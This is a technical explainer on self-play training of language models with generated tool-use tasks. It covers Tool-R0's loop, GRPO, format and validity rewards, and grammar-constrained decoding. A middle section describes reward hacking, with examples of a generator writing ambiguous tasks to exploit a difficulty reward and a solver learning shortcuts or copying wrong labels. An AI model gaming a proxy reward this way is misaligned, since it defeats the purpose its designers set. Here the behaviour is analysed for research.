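# Machine-checkable outputs and execution-based rewards for controlling the training tasks that language models write in self-play

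## How self-play with generated tasks works, and why the task writer needs checking

Self-play with generated tasks trains large language models without a human-written set of exercises. One model, the generator, writes tasks together with their answers. Another model, the solver, attempts the tasks, and a program grades the attempts and feeds the grades back into training. The generator and solver usually start as copies of one model, and in some systems a single model does both jobs. Papers also call the generator a proposer, challenger, conjecturer or curriculum agent. The method spread in 2025, largely because good human-written tasks are slow and expensive to collect, and researchers now use it for mathematics, programming, web search and software tool use.

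Usually nobody reads the tasks before training starts on them, so the solver learns any errors in the stored answers. Training also rewards the generator for its tasks, so errors that happen to earn high rewards become more frequent.

### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. For chat models the number often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces this network with a deterministic checking program. The program pays a fixed amount if the output is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the goal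 as maximising

J(θ) = E[ r(y, y\*) ], with (x, y\*) drawn from a dataset D and y sampled from the model,

where x is a task, y\* its gold answer (the stored answer used for grading) and y the model's attempt. "Correct" here means "agrees with y\*". In ordinary RLVR people have compiled D and vouch for the gold answers. Self-play puts the generator's output in the place of D, and the checking program goes on comparing attempts with y\* exactly as before, whether or not y\* is right.

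Most of the systems in this field update the model using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of outputs for one prompt, and each output gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a solver attempts a task four times and only the first attempt matches the gold answer, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The update makes the first attempt's tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) more likely and the others' less likely. Clipping limits how far one step can go, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. GRPO uses the group's average as its estimate of the expected reward, whereas PPO, an older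 method, needs an extra network to estimate it.

If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. The absolute size of the rewards doesn't matter either, because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others in its group, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 give the same advantages as before, +1.73 and −0.58. So if a flaw earns one of the generator's tasks 0.01 more reward than the others, training can push the generator towards that flaw as strongly as if the difference were a full point.

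### The loop, and where it came from

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes the self-play loop. The generator receives some input, such as a few past tasks, and writes a candidate task. The solver attempts it k times, and a verifier marks each attempt 1 or 0. The solver's reward for each attempt is its mark. The generator's reward depends on the solve rate, which is the average of the marks. A common choice is one minus the solve rate, provided that the solver neither always fails nor always succeeds. For example, two successes in eight attempts would give the generator a reward of 0.75. As the solver improves, old tasks become easy and yield lower rewards, which pushes the generator to write harder ones.

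Self-play itself is much older, with checkers, backgammon and Go as the famous cases. In those games both players have the same job and the rules settle who has won. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave the players different jobs. Two versions of one agent, named Alice and Bob, share an environment such as a small maze. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob t_B, the rewards are

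R_B = −γ t_B and R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A),

with γ a scaling constant. A task that takes Alice 5 steps and Bob 20 earns Alice 15γ. Alice pays for its own steps, so its best strategy is to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete. The scheme needs an environment that is nearly reversible or that allows resets.

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) scaled the idea up to a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects on a table, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds. The goal setter still needs programmed checks. The episode ends if Alice has moved nothing or knocked an object off the table, and Alice loses 3 points for leaving objects outside the permitted area. The method doesn't need a check for impossible goals, because Alice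 reached the arrangement from the same starting state as Bob, so its own trajectory is a solution.

Unlike Alice, a language model can write a task without carrying it out, so it can describe a job nobody can do or attach an answer nobody has derived. Much of the design work since 2025 has sought a substitute for Alice's trajectory. Zhao and colleagues run code to obtain the gold answer. *R-Zero* (2025) and Agent0 use the answer that most of the solver's attempts agree on, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some labels wrong. *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on a search engine, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge as a third role, to cover tasks that no program can grade. Such attempts are still the exception. The literature survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found studies concentrated in domains where a program can verify the result.

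### Tool-R0's training loop

The running example is the system in *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, February 2026), built to teach small models to use tools. The model reads a request and a tool menu (a list of callable functions with their parameters) and must output the right function call. The generator writes the question, tool menu and gold call for each task.

Generator and solver start from the same base model, in the main experiments the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and have separate weights from then on. Training runs for three iterations, each of which goes as follows:

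1. The generator trains for 50 GRPO steps while the solver stays frozen. Every prompt fixes a domain (one of 32, such as finance or travel), a single request or a short conversation, the number of tools and the number of gold calls. The generator writes four tasks per prompt, and its reward combines readable format, agreement between the parts of the task, and difficulty for the frozen solver.
2. The generator is now frozen in turn and writes 10,000 candidate tasks. A filter removes near-duplicates and tasks on which the solver's attempts agree too little with the gold call, then picks 2,000 of mixed difficulty and orders them from easy to hard.
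3. The solver trains for 50 GRPO steps on those 2,000 tasks, with a reward for producing a readable call close to the gold one.

The solver's average accuracy on five tool-use benchmarks rose from 24.85% to 47.84%. When Acikgoz and colleagues prompted the generator for tasks without training it, the solver reached 41.65%. When both roles shared one set of weights, the solver reached 30.42%, which they attribute to the two rewards changing the weights in conflicting ways. That problem may be specific to their setup, since Zhao and colleagues share weights and still report gains. Acikgoz and colleagues report no standard errors, so the six-point gain from training the generator is less certain than the overall gain.

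Those six points also make checking urgent, because training moves the generator towards whatever scores well, including mistakes. Tool-R0 has few external checks to catch these mistakes. The tools on its menu are descriptions with no working software behind them, so no call ever runs, and the solver is graded by comparing its call with the gold call.

### How a generated task can be bad

A well-posed task can be done by a solver, contains the information the solver needs, and has a correct gold answer or a correct grading program. In an invented example, the menu of functions contains `book_table`, which needs a restaurant, date, time and party size, and `cancel_booking`, which needs a booking number. The question is "Please book a table for four at Lucia's on 12 May at 19:00", and the gold call is `book_table` with those four values. Small changes can make this task ill-posed or useless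 for training, in different ways.

| Defect | Invented example | Can a program detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | The gold call lacks its closing bracket. | Yes. A parser fails on it. |
| Impossible | The question asks for a taxi to Lucia's, and nothing on the menu orders taxis. | If the gold call names a missing tool, yes. If it books a table instead, a lookup finds nothing wrong. |
| Underspecified | "Book us a table at Lucia's on 12 May", with 19:00 and a party of four in the gold call. | Often. A text search shows that the question contains neither value. Vaguer gaps escape. |
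| Wrongly labelled | "Book Lucia's for four on 12 May at 19:00. Last time we were six." The gold call has a party of six. | Only with an independent route to the right answer, such as code that the program can run. |
| Trivial | "Call `book_table` with restaurant Lucia's, date 12 May, time 19:00, party size 4." | Yes, by experiment. The solver gets every attempt right. |
| Repetitive | Five hundred requests that differ only in the restaurant's name. | Near-copies, yes, by comparing tasks with one another. The same task in fresh wording is harder to spot. |

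Wrong labels do the most direct damage. Suppose that three of the solver's four attempts at the booking for four are right, while the other repeats the generator's mistake and books for six. Under all-or-nothing grading the rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, but the mistake gets +1.73 and the correct attempts get −0.58 each. Such labels also occur in real generated data. Acikgoz and colleagues print one example to show how sophisticated the generator becomes by the third iteration. The request is for a round trip from New York to Paris in the first week of July 2023, but the gold call has the flight leave on 1 June.

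The solver's behaviour exposes some bad tasks, but solve rates are ambiguous. A solve rate of zero can mean that the task is impossible, that its label is wrong, or that the task is good but too hard for now. A high solve rate is also weak evidence that a task is sound when the task writer and solver come from the same base model, because they may share the same misunderstanding. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) points out that the tests and answers a model writes for its own tasks inherit that model's errors.

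Unlike the other defects, repetition can occur even when each task is fine on its own. Acikgoz and colleagues consistently saw repetitive, narrow output when they did not specify properties such as the domain and number of tools, and the range of tasks generated in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* narrowed over successive rounds. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents another tool-use system, reports that unguided generators often collapse into either ill-posed tasks or redundant templates.

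### Reward hacking by the generator and by the solver

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Hacking occurs when optimising a proxy reward, the one used in training, leads to poor performance on the true reward, which captures what the designers want. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that this condition is very strict. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that can choose actions by chance), it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, which for the proxy would mean giving the same reward for everything. Restricted sets of policies do allow useful unhackable proxies, but nobody has shown that a language model in training stays within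 such a set.

Replacing a learned reward model with a checking program does not remove the problem. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that verifiable rewards are narrow because they depend only on a checkable final answer, not on how the model reached it.

In self-play the generator and the solver have different rewards, so reward hacking means something different for each. The generator is meant to write tasks that teach the solver something useful, but its reward is a proxy that scores format, consistency and difficulty. Huang and colleagues warn that a generator rewarded only for medium difficulty often produces ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that merely appear to be of medium difficulty. In the restaurant example, the question could ask for a table for four at Lucia's at 19:00 "on 12 May or 13 May, either is fine", while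 the gold call says 12 May. The task parses, the tool exists, and every value in the gold call appears in the question. A solver that picks one of the two dates at random matches the gold call half the time, and the medium-difficulty score of Huang and colleagues is highest at a solve rate of one half. But the solver can learn nothing from the task except which date the generator happened to write down.

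The solver's true objective is to do what the user asked, and its proxy is matching the gold call. If the generator usually listed the needed tool first on the menu, a solver could earn reward by always choosing the first tool without reading the descriptions. It would fail whenever the needed tool was listed elsewhere. A solver that learns to reproduce the generator's labelling mistakes also fits the definition, even though the problem started with the generator.

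Bad tasks amount to hacking by the generator only when they outscore sound ones and training makes them more common, which is hard to see from any single task. Acikgoz and colleagues admit that their smaller models sometimes find tasks that pass the verifiable checks but give the solver poor supervision. They call such cases infrequent, without giving a rate, and expect them to become rarer with stronger base models.

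## Fixing the output format so that a program can read every task

A program can check a generated task only if it can find the question, the tool menu and the gold call in the generator's output. A small language model asked for a task may add commentary, omit the menu or stop halfway through the answer. Tool-R0 therefore specifies a layout and rewards the generator for following it.

### Four blocks and a complete task

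Acikgoz and colleagues require exactly four blocks, each between an opening and a closing tag. The `think` block holds the generator's private reasoning, `question` the user's request, `available_tools` the tool menu, and `tool_call_answer` the gold call or calls. The last two must be in JSON, a notation for data in which square brackets enclose lists and curly brackets enclose named fields. The restaurant booking would look like this, with plain labels in place of the tags:

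```
think
A restaurant booking needs one call. A cancellation tool gives
the solver something to choose between.

question
Please book a table for 4 at Lucia's on 12 May at 19:00.

available_tools
[
  {"name": "book_table",
   "description": "Book a table at a restaurant.",
   "parameters": {
     "restaurant": {"type": "string", "description": "Restaurant name"},
     "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Date of the visit"},
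     "time": {"type": "string", "description": "Time of arrival"},
     "party_size": {"type": "integer", "description": "Number of guests"},
     "required": ["restaurant", "date", "time", "party_size"]}},
  {"name": "cancel_booking",
   "description": "Cancel an existing booking.",
   "parameters": {
     "booking_number": {"type": "string", "description": "Booking number"},
     "required": ["booking_number"]}}
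]

tool_call_answer
[
  {"name": "book_table",
   "arguments": {"restaurant": "Lucia's", "date": "12 May",
                 "time": "19:00", "party_size": 4}}
]
```

The solver later sees only the question and the menu. The question has "4" rather than "four" because the generator's prompt requires every argument value to appear word for word in the question.

Arguments in a gold call must be flat primitives, meaning single strings, numbers, true/false values or nulls. A program can then easily compare calls and search the question for each value. But this rules out lists and nested objects, which real software often requires. A calendar tool may take a list of guests, and a shop's ordering tool may take a list of items, each with a quantity and size. The generator can write the guests as one string, "Ana, Ben", but a tool that requires a list would reject it. So the solver gets no practice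 in building nested arguments from these tasks.

The gold answer may contain two calls, but the generator writes both in advance and no tool runs. A task such as "find my booking number, then cancel that booking" doesn't fit this format, because the second call needs a value that only the first could return.

### Telling the generator what to write

The domain, context type, number of tools and number of gold calls that each prompt fixes form a specification s = (d, c, m, n). A program draws a new one for each training example as follows:

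- All 32 domains are equally likely, though users can change the weights.
- The context is a single request with probability 0.9 and a conversation with probability 0.1.
- A single request needs one call with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. A conversation always needs one, to limit ambiguity.
- For two calls the menu has three to five tools. For one call it has either two to four or five to eight.

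Overall, 82% of specifications ask for one call and 18% for two.

Acikgoz and colleagues argue that a generic instruction to "be diverse" leaves most of the model's probability on a few familiar patterns, while a specification that requires, for example, an insurance task with six tools pushes the model away from them. This explanation is plausible and fits the repetitive output they saw without specifications, but none of their ablations removes the specification, so the size of the effect is unknown.

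A program can also check the specification easily, since counting the tools and calls takes two lines of code. Yet no term in Tool-R0's published reward compares the counts with m and n, and both of the generated tasks that Acikgoz and colleagues print have smaller menus than the sampler would request. Their example from the first iteration has one tool, when the minimum is two. The flight and hotel task from the third iteration has two tools for two calls, when the minimum is three. These menus leave the solver little to choose between, because the first has only one tool and the second has only the two that the solver needs. A generator can therefore earn the full format reward for tasks that don't follow the specification and leave out part of the skill they were meant to train.

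Another way to control the menu is to have a program, rather than the generator, choose the tools. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), the program samples tools from a large repository, and the intended difficulty determines how many. A language model then writes a user, a goal, a first request and the expected calls based on those tools. The menu always has the right size, and the generator cannot invent a strange tool to suit its question. However, someone has to supply the repository, which Tool-R0 avoids because it is meant to train without any external data.

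### The format reward and partial credit

Tool-R0's format reward for the generator is the sum of three yes-or-no indicators:

r_fmt = 1[all four blocks found] + 1[tool menu parses] + 1[gold call parses].

The second indicator requires a JSON list of tool descriptions. The third requires a gold call that the program can also convert to a standard form with a name and arguments. If the gold call in the restaurant task were missing its closing bracket, the task would score 2 out of 3.

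In the published equations, the validity reward for agreement between the parts of a task adds at most 1, and the curriculum reward for difficulty and coherence adds at most 2. The maximum total is 6, so the format reward makes up half of it. The total in the training plots is about 0.98 by the second iteration, so the plots must use another scale, and the weights in the actual runs are uncertain.

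An all-or-nothing reward would give credit only when all three indicators hold, but GRPO provides no training signal when every reward in a group is equal. Suppose an untrained model writes four tasks, of which one lacks a menu, two have a broken gold call and the last is a paragraph of chat. All four would score 0. Partial credit separates the nearly readable tasks from the chat, so training can start. Acikgoz and colleagues give the same reason for also grading the solver's format in steps, with 0.3 for the tag, 0.3 for content that parses and 0.4 for at least one call in the standard form.

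*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes tool-use training with a single binary reward that covers both format and correctness. Its queries and tools come from existing training data, so no generator has to learn to write readable tasks first. All-or-nothing scoring is reasonable when the starting model already gets some attempts fully right. For a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with four blocks to fill, partial credit is safer, provided that a separate filter, like the one in Tool-R0, keeps partly readable tasks out of the solver's training data.

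### Strict and lenient parsers

A strict parser accepts only text that follows the JSON standard exactly. Tool-R0's parser for the solver's answers is far more forgiving. It accepts Python's notation with single quotes, and JSON inside the markers that chat models put around code. It then normalises the result, which means converting common variants into one canonical form, a list of calls with a name and arguments. By these rules, the three answers below are the same call:

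```
{'name': 'cancel_booking', 'arguments': {'booking_number': 'A17'}}
[{"function": {"name": "cancel_booking",
               "arguments": {"booking_number": "A17"}}}]
[{"name": "cancel_booking", "booking_number": "A17"}]
```

Without normalisation, the grader would mark some correct answers wrong because of their formatting. This would also distort the generator's difficulty reward, which depends on how often the solver matches the gold call, so a sound task could look too hard. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book of measurements on running language models, reports a case in which a standard parser could not read one model's calls because the model wrapped them in its own format. The model's measured accuracy was 0.105, but it scored 0.975 on questions where the right response was to call nothing, because the parser counted unreadable calls as no calls.

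A lenient parser may find a call where the model wrote none. Tool-R0 gives zero reward to answers with ellipsis placeholders such as `[...]`. The rule matters because Python treats three dots as a valid value, so a parser that accepts Python's notation can read `[...]` as a list with one item. The solver's prompt contains a template call with three dots, which a weak model might copy.

Lenient parsing is more suitable for the solver's output than for the generator's. The grader only has to parse the solver's answer, but the generator's menu goes into the solver's prompt, so any errors in it become part of the task. The generator's parser still needs some tolerance, because the prompt and the restaurant task list parameters directly under `parameters`, while the printed flight and hotel task puts them one level deeper, under `properties`.

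### Rewarding the format or forcing it

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents the generator from writing tasks that a program cannot read, whereas the generator learns from a reward to avoid them only after it has written many. A language model writes one token at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. A constrained decoder tracks the position in a formal grammar, sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one. After `"party_size":`, for example, a grammar that requires an integer would allow digits but not letters. The output is then guaranteed to parse unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

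The usual worry is that the constraint makes the content worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that it need not. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and let Z_t be the share of probability on allowed tokens at step t along the correct answer. Then

P_constrained(correct) = P(correct) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T).

Z_t never exceeds 1, so the constraint cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the grammar permits that answer. If the model would give the correct answer with probability 0.6 and puts 10% of its probability at one step on illegal tokens, the constraint raises 0.6 to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The proof doesn't cover grammars that interfere with the model's reasoning.

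Experiments disagree about how much harm occurs in practice, and about its source. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free answers with structured ones on mathematics, science and logic problems. In six open-weight models, merely asking for a format cost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy on average, and enforcing it cost another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer recovered most of the loss, and three of the four commercial models showed almost no loss when they were only asked for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite pattern on 200 school mathematics problems:

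| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for the format lowered scores only slightly, while enforcing it lowered them by between 1.2 and 25.3 points. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints helped weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of the very large Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most apparent losses to comparisons in which the prompts or expected formats differ, and in their matched comparisons constrained decoding did as well as free decoding or better. Such differences probably explain some of the conflict between these results. A model that is only asked for JSON may reason in prose first, and a grammar that starts at the first token prevents this. Still,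 drops of 25 and 57 points are reason enough to test the exact model and grammar before relying on them.

Lee and colleagues warn against extending their result to function calling, where a grammar can encode correctness as well as presentation. More specific grammars seem to help there. On about 100 tasks that each came with their own JSON schema (a description of the required fields), *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a grammar built from the schema beat a general JSON grammar, which beat free decoding. But a call can fit the schema and still be wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that parsed from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid JSON every time, and the schema did not change their accuracy.

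None of these experiments had a model write training tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about the generator. *STAGE* (2026) comes closest, because it compares using a grammar with training the model, on a task where the model extracts data from text into JSON. For an untrained Qwen3-4B, the grammar raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the values fell from 69.1% to 66.9%. Training without a grammar raised value accuracy by 22 points, and adding the grammar afterwards made the trained model slightly worse. As *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a constraint applied only at inference doesn't change the model's learned behaviour. A generator that learns the format through reward can later write its 10,000 candidate tasks without a grammar.

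Forcing the format is most useful early in training, when a weak generator would otherwise waste many attempts. Tool-R0's layout suits a compromise in which the model thinks and writes the question freely, and a grammar constrains only the menu and the gold call. The training code must then use the same mask when it computes the update, because GRPO uses the probabilities under which the model sampled its output.

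A stricter format could allow only tool names from the menu that the generator has just written. This would guarantee that the gold call names an existing tool, but it could hide mistakes. For instance, if the question is a request for a taxi and the menu has no `order_taxi` tool, the constraint might lead the generator to call `book_table` instead. That call would pass a lookup that would have caught the missing `order_taxi`.

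### When every task parses

In Tool-R0, the generator's format reward saturates within the first of three iterations. After that, nearly every task earns the full 3 points, and a reward that is the same for every task doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. Suppose four tasks earn totals of 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 and 2.0, the last because its gold call doesn't parse. Their advantages are +0.73, +0.57, +0.42 and −1.72, so training mainly discourages the task that doesn't parse and encourages the other three, even the weakest. If the fourth task also parses and earns 5.0, the advantages become +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, and are determined by the validity and curriculum rewards. The format reward is still worth keeping because it would penalise the generator if it started producing broken output again.

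A task can earn the full format score and still be very bad. Its question could be the placeholder "User request here", which Tool-R0 relies on a model judge to catch, or its gold call could cancel a booking when the user wants to make one. Parsing shows only that a program can read the outputs, although Acikgoz and colleagues say that the format reward makes them "verifiable and executable".

Tool-R0 also misses type errors, because it checks only that required parameters are present. The menu declares that `party_size` is an integer, but the gold call could give it as the string "four", which software expecting an integer would reject. The solver's grader treats 4 and "4" as equal, but not 4 and "four", so a solver that correctly answers 4 would receive an accuracy reward of 0.875, while one that copies the mistake would receive 1. Acikgoz and colleagues omit type checks to limit the computation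 needed for the reward. The saving is small, because checking four values against their declared types takes almost no computation compared with the eight solver attempts that the difficulty reward already requires for every task.

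## Checking the answer against the tools and the wording of the question

A task that parses can still have a gold call that doesn't fit its question. Tool-R0 tests the fit with a validity reward, which compares the question, the tool menu and the gold call with one another. This doesn't require working tools, because the program only looks up names and searches text.

### The three terms of the validity reward

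Acikgoz and colleagues define the reward as

r_valid = 0.4 · 1[n\* ∈ T] + 0.4 · 1[req(n\*) ⊆ keys(a\*)] + 0.2 · 1[vals(a\*) ↪ q],

where T is the tool menu, q the question, n\* the tool name in the gold call and a\* its arguments. Each bracket is worth 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The hooked arrow means "appears in".

The first term checks that the tool exists. A call to `order_taxi` fails this check when the menu offers only `book_table` and `cancel_booking`, and so does a misspelling such as `bookTable`. Such a call presumably loses the second 0.4 as well, because the menu has no parameter list to compare it with.

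The second term checks that the call includes every parameter the menu marks as required, so a booking without `party_size` fails. It does not check for extra parameters. If the gold call adds `"seating": "terrace"`, which `book_table` does not accept, the call still gets full credit for this term, although a real booking system might refuse it. The generator also writes the list of required parameters, and if it leaves the list empty, any call passes this check.

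The third term, value grounding, requires every value in the gold call, except true/false values and nulls, to appear in the question as a whole word or phrase. The value 4 matches "a table for 4" but not "14 May" or "2024", where the 4 is part of a longer number. This term catches invented values, such as a 19:00 booking for a user who never mentioned a time. Exempting true/false values is sensible because a user asking for a window seat wouldn't write "true", but it also lets `"window_seat": true` pass when the user asked for the aisle.

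Grounding is scored as all or nothing. A generator loses the whole 0.2 for even one unmatched value, so it gets no credit for reducing six unmatched values to one.

The validity reward is weaker than the "compiler-like gate" that Acikgoz and colleagues call it. A compiler refuses to build a program that calls an undefined function, whereas this reward only lowers the task's score, and a later filter selects the tasks that reach the solver. Programmers also usually call functions that somebody else has defined, but Tool-R0's generator writes both the menu and the call, so it can always add a tool that suits its call. Full marks on the first two terms therefore show that the menu and call agree, but not that the tool is realistic or does what the user wants.

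### The flight and hotel task, value by value

A good test of these terms is the task that Acikgoz and colleagues print from the third iteration, in which the gold call for the flight gives a departure date in the wrong month. The user wants to fly two people in business class from New York to Paris and back "in first week of July 2023" and to book one night at a central Paris hotel. The two gold calls contain eleven values.

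| Parameter | Gold value | Wording in the question | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `departureCity` | New York | "from New York" | Yes |
| `arrivalCity` | Paris | "to Paris" | Yes |
| `departureDate` | 2023-06-01 | "first week of July 2023" | No |
| `arrivalDate` | 2023-06-02 | "first week of July 2023" | No |
| `passengerCount` | 2 | "two passengers" | No |
| `cabinClass` | business | "business class" | Yes |
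| `city` | Paris | "central Paris" | Yes |
| `checkInDate` | 2023-06-02 | no separate date | No |
| `checkOutDate` | 2023-06-03 | "one night" | No |
| `guestCount` | 2 | "two passengers" | No |
| `locationPreference` | central | "central Paris" | Yes |

Five of the eleven values match. Both tools are among those available and every required parameter is present, so the task scores 0.8 out of 1.

Four of the six failures are dates, which are wrong because they are in June. The other two are 2s, which are correct and fail only because the question has the word "two" instead of the digit. If the generator changed every date to July, the task would still earn 0.8, because "2023-07-01" doesn't appear in the question either. So the term lowers the task's score but gives the generator no reason to correct the dates.

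The task has other faults that no search for values could find. The menu describes `arrivalDate` as the date of arrival for the round-trip flight. If that means landing in Paris, the call has no return date. If it means arriving back home, the hotel night begins on the day the travellers leave. "First week of July" also allows seven departure dates, so even a gold call with a July date would penalise a solver that chose another day that week. Tool-R0's difficulty reward and later filter might still catch the task, since a solver that reads the month correctly will never match the gold call.

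### What a grounding failure costs

A grounding failure removes 0.2 of the 6 points possible under the published equations, or 3.3%. That is less than the 0.25 points for one step on the five-point scale that Tool-R0's model judge uses to rate a task's coherence.

How a failed check affects training depends on the other tasks in the GRPO group. If four tasks are otherwise equal, training discourages only the one that failed. But suppose the ungrounded task does well on difficulty and coherence and scores 3 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 5.4, while three grounded tasks score 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2. The advantages are then +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training encourages the ungrounded task most and discourages two of the grounded ones.

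The real weights may be different, because Acikgoz and colleagues don't explain the scale of the plotted total, which reaches about 0.98. The curriculum reward in their plots levels off near 0.9, although its printed maximum is 2. These numbers would roughly fit if each of the three rewards had a maximum of 1 and the total were their average, since (1 + 1 + 0.9)/3 is 0.97. A grounding failure would then lower the total by 6.7% of the maximum, twice the share in the printed equations. Most late tasks would also have to pass the grounding check, because a typical validity reward of 0.8 would lower the average to 0.90. The flight and hotel task would then be atypical. This is a guess from three plotted numbers, though, and other scales could produce them.

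### Where verbatim matching goes wrong

The invented cases below show both kinds of error. In the first five, the gold answer is wrong but passes the check because every value in it matches. In the other five, the check rejects a correct gold answer.

| Question | Gold answer | Correct? | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fly me from Paris to New York" | departure New York, arrival Paris | No | Passes |
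| "A table for 4 on 12 May" | party of 12 on 12 May | No | Passes |
| "Cancel booking A17" | `confirm_booking` with A17 | No | Passes |
| "Book Lucia's for 4, but only if we can sit outside" | `book_table` with Lucia's and 4 | No | Passes |
| "Book Lucia's for 4 and cancel booking A17" | only the `book_table` call | No | Passes |
| "A table for two" | party of 2 | Yes | Fails |
| "A table for tomorrow", asked on 11 May | date 12 May | Yes | Fails |
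| "Send a 2 kg parcel" | weight 2000, in grams | Yes | Fails |
| "A seat in premium economy" | cabin `premium_economy` | Yes | Fails |
| "Cancel my table at Lucia's" | booking number A17, found by an earlier search | Yes | Fails |

One of the two causes of the false passes is that the check ignores the role of a value. It only tests whether "12" occurs somewhere in the question, so a 12 in the date is enough. The problem is worse in tasks with a conversation, because the generator puts the whole conversation into the question block. If the user first asks for a table for 4 and later changes the number to 5, a gold call for 4 still passes.

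The other cause is that the program checks in only one direction. It searches the question for each value in the gold call, but doesn't check whether the gold call covers everything in the question. The score therefore doesn't change if the gold call leaves out a condition or a second request. The choice of tool doesn't affect the score either, as long as the tool is on the menu.

The false failures all involve values that the solver would have to work out. Some are hard to avoid even in Tool-R0's own examples. The printed flight tool gives `premium_economy` as a sample cabin class, so a question that says "premium economy" with a space fails to match the menu's spelling. The model judge's instructions give "Book a flight to Paris on Dec 5th" as an example of a perfect question, but a gold call with the date 2023-12-05 would lose the grounding points.

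In a system with working tools, it is normal for one call to use the result of another. A rule that values must appear verbatim in the question would penalise tasks that need this, unless the program also searched the earlier results. Tool-R0's format already excludes such tasks.

### Why the rule encourages copying

The generator's prompt requires the question to include the exact argument values, because otherwise the agent "cannot solve the task". The agent can't work out a booking time that nobody has mentioned, but any competent solver can turn "two passengers" into 2. So the prompt and the reward both push the generator towards questions that already contain the arguments in their final form.

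The flight and hotel task could earn full validity marks if its question were "Book a round trip from New York to Paris, leaving on 2023-06-01 and arriving on 2023-06-02, for 2 passengers in business class, and a central Paris hotel for 2 guests from 2023-06-02 to 2023-06-03." All eleven values would then match, and the month would no longer be an error because the question asks for June.

The best argument for the rule is that the gold call is much more likely to be right when the generator copies its argument values into the question. This matters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that confuses June with July. However, the solver has less to learn. It must still choose the tools and put each value in the right slot, but it gets no practice in resolving dates, converting units or counting people.

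Some of the results fit this explanation. Acikgoz and colleagues sorted the solver's mistakes before and after training. Structural errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or making the wrong number of calls, fell by nearly half. Semantic errors, which include wrong argument values, also fell but remained the main bottleneck. The trained model's lowest score was 20.86% on SNIPS, a benchmark adapted from research on spoken requests, compared with 83.00% on SealTool. Neither result is strong evidence, because the untrained model also did worst on SNIPS, at 4.29%, and no ablation removes the grounding term. Training one generator with the term and another without it, and then testing the solvers on requests with "tomorrow" and "the two of us", would settle the matter with fairly little work.

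### Matching by type instead of by spelling

A less literal check would convert the wording of the question and the gold value to a common form before comparing them. The program would look up the parameter's type in the menu, find phrases in the question that could express a value of that type, convert them, and check whether any of them matches the gold value. For an integer, it would accept both "2" and "two". For a date, it would need the date of the request to resolve "tomorrow". The flight tool declares its dates only as strings, so the menu would also have to mark which strings are dates.

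With such a check, both 2s in the flight and hotel task would pass, and the four June dates would fail because they lie outside the first week of July. The failures would then be the actual mistakes. The program could also distinguish three results where verbatim matching has two:

- The question supports the value, as "two passengers" supports 2.
- The question contradicts the value, as July contradicts 2023-06-01.
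- The question leaves the value open, as "first week of July" does for 2023-07-01.

The last result matters because a looser check could easily let such tasks through. The date 1 July is consistent with the question, but the solver has no way to infer that the generator picked the 1st. Verbatim matching penalises this task, even if only by accident.

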